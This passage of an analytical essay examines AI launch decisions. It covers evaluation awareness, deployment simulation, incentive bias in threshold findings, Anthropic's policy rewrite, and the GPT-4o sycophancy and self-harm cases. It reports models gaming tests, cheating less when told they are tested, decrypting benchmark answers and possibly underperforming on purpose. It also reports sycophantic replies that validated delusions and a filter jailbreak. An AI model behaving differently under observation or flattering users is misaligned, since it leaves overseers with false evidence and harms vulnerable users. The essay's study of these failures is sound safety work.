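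Ordinary use also changes as users find new purposes for a model and the developer connects it to new tools. Williams and colleagues tracked failure rates over time and found that the typical variation within a single model's period of use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of this variation occurred because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions after release. A sign-off that was accurate on launch day may therefore no longer fully describe the product a month later.

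### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. This contributes to the evaluation gap, the difference between how a model performs in pre-release tests and how it behaves in use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that reliable pre-release testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

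Recognising a test is often easy for a model. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of tests and real conversations and asked it to identify the tests. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". A model that can identify tests when asked may not consider the question while working. But in tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.018 per cent in real conversations.

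Models' awareness of being tested also seems to increase as they improve. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described a rise from 1–2 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental model. In a March 2026 post, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about the test situation over the course of training meant to improve their abilities. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. These findings come from different tests and measures, so they show the direction of change better than its speed.

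For a launch sign-off, the important question is whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In 2025 Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. Researchers have since found more direct evidence by altering that awareness. When Anthropic suppressed one of the internal signals that Claude Opus 4.6 uses to represent being in a test, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. According to a passage from the system card, reproduced in a forum discussion started by Ivanov, the resulting rate was higher than that of Claude Opus 4.5 but still below that of Sonnet 4.5. Hobbhahn also reported that removing awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common.

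A small experiment in November 2026 found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The author calls the work tentative, and most tests contain weaker clues than a sentence announcing the test. Still, a developer who ran only the version with the sentence would have thought the newer model much more honest than it was.

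Awareness of being tested can distort tests of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. That would make a model look better at searching than it is. A model that deliberately does badly to hide an ability is a greater danger for a sign-off. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that a company could then release the model without the safeguards, monitoring and access limits it needs.

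There is also evidence that tests can make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning it would normally respect.

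This usefully corrects the idea that models always behave better when they recognise a test. It offers less reassurance about clean results, because a model that correctly guesses what the testers want to see is the one most likely to produce them. If a model recognises 99 per cent of 3,000 trials and always behaves well when it does, only 30 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't. A clean result would then bound its failure rate in those conditions at only about 10 per cent. This is a worst case, since most models don't change their behaviour so completely, but a company can't dismiss it without measuring the effect.

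Companies have begun to measure evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reviews the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit conversations, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema argues that Anthropic did little to estimate how those choices would have differed without the awareness, or even whether the model would have behaved better or worse. Readers of the card therefore cannot tell how far to adjust the results.

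OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) sets out the strengths and limits of the company's methods. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect, so OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour.

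### Forecasting failures from real conversations

Engineers and regulators in other fields improve their tests by comparing the results with what happens afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues recommend the same for AI. For example, if monitoring after release showed that a model's code worked but users often misunderstood it, the developer could add a test of the code's readability. The comparison is most informative when the developer has made a numerical prediction, because such a prediction can turn out to be wrong.

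Williams and colleagues call their method for making such predictions deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove the last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counts the failures, and the failure rate is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

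The researchers tested deployment simulation on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of failure before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective. Half of all the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For a real rate of 10 failures per 100,000 replies, that means a forecast between about 7 and 15. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts.

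The method did less well against a simple baseline, the assumption that each failure would be as common in the new model as in the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but no better overall. Many of the rates had barely changed, which made the baseline hard to improve on. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight of 11 cases. A launch review most needs to catch these changes, but 11 cases is a small sample for judging the method.

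The method's worst error was on calculator hacking, where the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. They estimate that if they had tested on a perfect copy of the live product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and they have since fixed what they think was the main cause. Until they show this improvement on a new release, a company relying on the method would have to allow for an occasional forecast that is far too low.

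The results on evaluation awareness are stronger. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones. The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody had listed. An automated search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. However, the researchers established this only after the release, and for one fairly common failure.

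The same grader produces both the forecast and the real rate, so any failure it can't detect is missing from both. The forecast could then look accurate while users were still encountering that failure. To detect some kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, so it would miss more if that reasoning no longer revealed the model's intentions.

The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding product, and it simulated only one reply at a time. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate could occur nearly 50 times in 10 million messages, and a company would need other tests to find it.

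Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems, and a developer can't safely run an unreleased model on the real ones. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a model was shown a real session and an imitation and had to pick the real one, it at first chose the imitation 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original code and records of past tool responses, among other things. Before GPT-5.5 was released, the simulations also indicated that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI says such findings have informed its launch decisions but doesn't name a launch it changed because of them.

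Outsiders can't run the full method because they don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough for an outside group to notice a large discrepancy in a company's claims about ordinary chat. But for the kinds of failure most relevant to agents, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest, so public data is least useful for agents, whose mistakes can do the most direct damage.

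In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed another approach for failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful reply, even when the probability was tiny, rather than recording only whether a reply was harmful. The highest probabilities in a sample tend to rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so researchers can use a few thousand prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt among millions is to produce a harmful reply. The estimate assumes that later prompts will resemble the earlier ones, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers looking for something new.

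## How deadlines and costly thresholds affect the decision

Test results usually leave room for judgement, and the people judging them know what each conclusion would cost the company. Companies tied expensive safeguards to capability thresholds to make sure the safeguards got built, but this also gives them a reason to conclude that a model is still below the threshold.

### How honest staff can reach a biased finding

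Suppose a framework requires six months of security work before the release of any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A new model's test scores are close to the threshold, experts disagree, and staff put the chance that it is over the threshold at 30 per cent. Clearing a dangerous model would cause a loss *D*, and holding back a safe one would cause a loss *C*. If *p* is the chance that the model is over the threshold, holding it back has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*).

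If the staff count *D* as 9 and *C* as 1, they should declare the model over the threshold whenever *p* exceeds 10 per cent, so they declare this one. If the security work would take three years and could ruin the company, and they count *C* as 9 too, the cut-off rises to 50 per cent and they clear the same model on the same evidence.

The framework presents the finding as a fact about the model, so a reader who sees "below the threshold" in a system card will take it as a statement about what the model can do. In this example, the finding partly reflects the cost of the safeguards. Nobody lied or misread a test, and it can be reasonable to weigh costs before delaying a product.

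Staff can also introduce bias by checking alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones. Suppose a model is over the threshold, and each round of tests has an 80 per cent chance of showing it. If staff run one round and accept the result, they miss the danger 20 per cent of the time. If they accept a reassuring result at once but repeat an alarming one twice, and act only if all three rounds agree, they miss it about 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³, assuming the rounds are independent). Each repeat is easy to defend because alarming results are sometimes mistakes.

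### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky gives the most direct account of this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he explains why he led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy. The piece and the rewritten policy both came out on 24 February. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its version.

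The old policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had reached ASL-3, and people generally understood the levels above it to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Triggers included a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction, or one that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

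Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought the public would have gained little from it. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he wished the pressure weren't there.

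This testimony is credible because it is unflattering and comes from someone who was in a position to know. But Karnofsky was also arguing for removing the rule he blamed, and pressure to reach a finding doesn't prove that the finding was wrong. Anthropic's own records support his account on one point, that the evidence was ambiguous. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

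Anthropic had also found a partial remedy. Crossing that threshold would have required it to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Instead of relying only on the disputed finding, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Its staff then had less to gain from finding that a model fell below it. A company can commit to a report in every case much more easily than to a pause that might last years.

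### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky also believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the policy or something very much like it. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen for such requests, largely because of the pressure the policy created. Other departments then had to build the filters into live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions and get partner companies to run the same protections. Most of these people had other priorities. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, a senior official could coordinate the work and intervene when a decision threatened it.

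Writing a public report on these safeguards also helped. According to Karnofsky, staff who wanted to loosen a filter would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Even so, contractors' chats went unfiltered for eleven months, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

One commenter on his post doubted that it was much of a success, estimating that anyone could jailbreak any model for a particular question with about ten hours' work. The commenter's main example concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had excluded from the protections at that point. One of the testers behind the example replied that they had later bypassed the biological filters too, but that this had taken more like 40 person-hours, and that they had reported the flaw, which was then fixed. Forty person-hours is a modest obstacle for a determined group, although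 repeated attempts give the company more chances to detect them through monitoring.

The results for security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in security overall, but also to concentrate on a few measures to protect model weights, especially limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the data limits.

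Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect. It reasoned that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that threat. This argument is plausible, but a company under pressure can reduce the burden of a threshold by changing the safeguard it requires, as well as by finding that the model falls short of it. A reader who sees only that the company met its standard would miss such a change.

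Karnofsky also warns that when people think a requirement is unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its wording while losing sight of its purpose. In the preparations for ASL-4, he instead observed a loss of urgency. The goals were so daunting and vague that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

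### Between safe and dangerous

These policies originally rested on the assumption that tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. A company would then either have its safeguards ready or announce that it was going ahead under dangerous conditions, and the announcement might prompt governments to act. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 undermined this assumption.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping someone build a weapon was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort, including a well-funded randomised controlled trial. Karnofsky calls the gap between these two points the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it.

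The grey zone makes it hard to decide where a threshold should go. A company that has to act as soon as it can't show that a model is safe may bear large costs for years without evidence that would persuade anyone else to do the same, but if it waits for proof of danger, it may act too late. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused in the grey zone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. The opposing argument is that a company shouldn't sell a product it can't show is safe, and regulators in some other industries take roughly this view. Karnofsky says he would like governments to adopt a similar rule for AI, modelled on US drug approval, but he doesn't think one company can impose it on itself while others carry on.

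The May 2025 decision is also evidence against a simple version of the incentive argument. Anthropic accepted new burdens when the evidence was ambiguous, and OpenAI did the same when it rated Astra Critical despite a weaker result from an outside tester. But in both cases the safeguards were feasible for the company. Neither case shows how a company would judge equally ambiguous evidence if the result were a pause of several years. Outsiders also hear far more about the thresholds a company says it has crossed than about close calls where it decided it had not crossed one.

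### Anthropic's rewrite

Version 3.0 of the policy removed the rule that caused most of this pressure. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

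| | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and deployment, unless a rival is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause; delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| AI research thresholds | One for doing an entry-level researcher's work, another for dramatically speeding up AI progress | One, for fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year |
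| Security against state-backed theft | A requirement at a higher safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safety planning | Required safeguards for each threshold | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Risk assessment | A case that the model is below each threshold or has the matching safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a model that could transform research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. To keep either promise, Anthropic needs to know a lot about other companies, and it admits that it often won't. It has also kept the ASL-3 protections,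 which apply regardless of what other companies do.

Even the old policy had exceptions. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global disaster. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

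Anthropic dropped the entry-level research threshold two weeks after saying that it was struggling to rule it out. It may have done so because it was about to cross the threshold, or because it wanted to replace a subjective test with one that better matches the danger. The timing fits both explanations, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, which makes it less likely that Anthropic made it at the last minute to avoid the threshold.

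Anthropic has since refined the new threshold twice. Under the July 2026 version, a model reaches it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In the policy's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold improvement in effective computing power would bring an 81-fold one if progress doubled in speed. This definition is much more precise than "dramatic acceleration", but people at the company still have to judge whether automation was the cause.

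### The argument over flexible rules

GovAI's researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, at first disliked the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. Disclosing high risk in a report would not provoke the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. In their view, Anthropic could have kept more firm commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

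GovAI was persuaded mainly by a comparison of Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it believed it would then lose its position and its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its model added little to the risk rivals were already creating. Or it could openly drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because its researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

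Critics reply that flexible rules leave more room for motivated reasoning. If the threshold and its consequence are fixed, outsiders can at least ask whether a company crossed the threshold and did what it promised. A company that weighs everything case by case can nearly always find a respectable reason to proceed. Karnofsky accepts this objection as "fair as far as it goes". He answers that binding rules can commit a company to the wrong action in a fast-changing field, and that staff can describe a risk more honestly when their conclusion doesn't trigger a disaster for the company.

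The second half of that answer is only partly convincing. Removing the automatic pause removes one reason to understate risk, but a report that called a model dangerous could still frighten customers and investors or bring in regulators. The chief executive and the official in charge of the new policy also approve each report. The new arrangement probably makes it easier to admit moderate risks, but whether Anthropic would admit to a severe one is untested.

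Several commenters were more concerned about trust. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. He compared the change to a website that promises never to share private messages and then uses a clause allowing it to rewrite the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier assurances the commenter had cited, answered that the text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause and that changing the text later was a separate matter. The distinction makes little difference to anyone relying on the promise, since the company could change the rule as soon as it began to hurt the company. Karnofsky has replied to this general complaint that the revision took a year of hard work, so the policy was not easy to change.

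The same commenter had argued for years that no company could protect its weights from state-backed hackers without drastically slowing down, and says Anthropic employees dismissed him. If he is right, Anthropic could have foreseen much of the later pressure when it made the commitment. Karnofsky admits he also had doubts about this kind of security, but thought it was worth starting with an agreed ideal and working out the rest later.

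Results under the new policy offer some support for setting achievable goals. In its roadmap, Anthropic aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal in October, after comparing the system with reward programmes it had run for its biological weapons filters between April and September. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and it was moderately confident of reaching the goal when it set it.

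### Deadlines

A launch date can affect a finding even if no expensive threshold is involved. Staff with less time run fewer trials and try less hard to draw out a model's full ability. Both shortcuts tend to make the model look safer, which biases a rushed test towards approval.

Even a deadline meant to improve safety can make testing less thorough. Anthropic concluded that the three-month testing schedule in its first policy had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. One round ran late and would have failed a review that checked only whether it was on time. Staff used the extra time to improve how they drew out the model's abilities, and Anthropic judged that this made the results better.

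Commercial deadlines can greatly reduce the time available for testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test some models from months to days. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation could explain part of the reduction, but it would help less with slow work such as expert attacks on a model. That month, OpenAI also released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, although some of its testers had felt that something was off.

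Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies needed to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

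The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without a rule forcing it to. Karnofsky had predicted that no leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's, though strictly speaking management made this decision separately from the policy. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 7 per cent at the market open after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but companies may overestimate how badly investors will react to a short delay.

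Anthropic is also trying a rule that depends less on disputed findings. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The wait applies whatever the safety tests show, so nobody can shorten it by interpreting the results generously, though someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier. Safety experts had welcomed earlier slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic, but some told Fortune (2026) in September that the companies needed to do more.

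### Who can object

Staff who disagree with a reassuring finding can correct some of this bias if they feel able to speak up. In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October and described claims that some material had gone to an outside safety organisation.

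A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers described events differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that the company's messages about their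 dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who was right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has legitimate reasons to protect information that could help attackers or competitors, and neither account links the dismissals to a particular launch decision. But the dismissals can make colleagues more cautious either way. If talking to an outside evaluator might get them fired, some will keep doubts about a borderline finding to themselves.

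To address this problem, Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously and requires that a board member be able to receive any report about the official who runs the policy. It also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These rules protect people who report a broken commitment more clearly than people who disagree about whether a borderline model crosses a threshold. The three researchers had also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company, and METR was among the monitors OpenAI named in November.

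## Harms after release that no required test covered

Staff who doubt a model are in a weak position if no required test supports them, as happened to the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Within days of the release, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas. Launch tests also didn't measure how ChatGPT handled distressed people in long conversations, or the harms from the antisemitic posts and sexualised images that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced.

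### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, ten days before the update. The framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, but it applies to incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. A change of personality would not normally qualify, and even a full review would have looked at weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement rather than personality.

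OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came closer to the problem. It reported that some early testers seemed to be forming a bond with the model, using phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign and said it would study emotional reliance further. But it discussed them under effects on society, separately from the four risk categories that could block a release. OpenAI tested one of those categories, persuasion, by measuring whether the model changed people's political opinions, a test that would not have detected flattery.

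OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) details how the update passed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's responses, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. Users sometimes rate agreement highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

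OpenAI then put the combined model through four kinds of checks. Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with sensitive topics such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved. A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

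The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it, and OpenAI hadn't asked its hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers still said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results over these impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

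The user trial was a particularly poor check on this fault because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both in training the model and as one of the measures in such trials. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in a trial that measures approval. A larger trial might have helped to catch a rare failure, but here it would only have measured the same misleading signal more precisely.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio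 signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These examples don't show how common such replies were.

After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions.
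- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would improve its automated tests and user trials, including its checks on whether models follow the Model Spec, its public document on how they should behave.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

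The launch process failed in both coverage and response. OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but no release test checked for it, and a warning from testers didn't change the decision to launch. OpenAI had some reason to proceed, since someone probably feels uneasy about most launches and a company can't stop for every hunch. But only the testers were likely to notice a change in the model's character, and the launch process gave their doubts no formal weight. OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly after the release and explaining the mistake in public.

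OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' impressions is the most important change, because it could have reversed the April decision. Outsiders have had little way to check it. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes, and asked who had approved the update and what score a model had to reach before release.

### Distress in long conversations

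OpenAI's safety tests already covered self-harm when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. The system card lists self-harm among the subjects for outside testers, many of whom held multi-turn conversations with the model. OpenAI left emotional reliance for later study. The card doesn't list delusions or mania among the risks OpenAI tested.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, on behalf of the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, argues that the company tested for self-harm risks almost entirely with single prompts. It cites results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with GPT-5. According to PPC Land, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on identifying self-harm content in single prompts but 73.5 per cent in longer exchanges. The gap suggests that single-prompt tests were a poor guide to how the model handled longer conversations, but it doesn't establish which tests OpenAI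 ran before the 2024 launch. The outside testers' longer conversations also weaken the complaint's claim, although those sessions would have been much shorter than months of daily use.

Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after seven months of using ChatGPT. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have contributed. Rolling it back restored an earlier version of the same model, so the rollback could not have fixed the kind of failure his parents describe.

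On 26 August, the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in general terms in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said its early protections had focused on acute self-harm. A user who felt invincible after two nights without sleep might get a curious, encouraging reply instead of advice to rest.

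The complaint also objects to the rules themselves. Shortly before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse self-harm requests with guidance on supporting the user. The new guidance told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", and to encourage people to seek support and offer them crisis resources. This approach is reasonable in one respect, since a flat refusal could leave someone feeling rejected. But staff who graded replies against the guidance could pass each one without noticing that the conversation as a whole was making the person worse.

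The Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that the earlier launch "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to a week. It quotes an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

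These are the claims of one side in court, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out important circumstances. The families' cases were still before a San Francisco court on 1 December 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). There were 33 coordinated suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued in October, arguing that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety and used sycophancy to keep people engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If any of these cases reaches trial, internal launch records may become public and settle some of the questions about testing.

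OpenAI has changed both ChatGPT and its tests. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On 3 October, the company updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It also wrote two new tests and ran them on the updated model and the August version. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that stayed within OpenAI's rules.

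| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model | Available when the August model launched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | No |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | No |
| Self-harm: stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | Yes |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | Yes |

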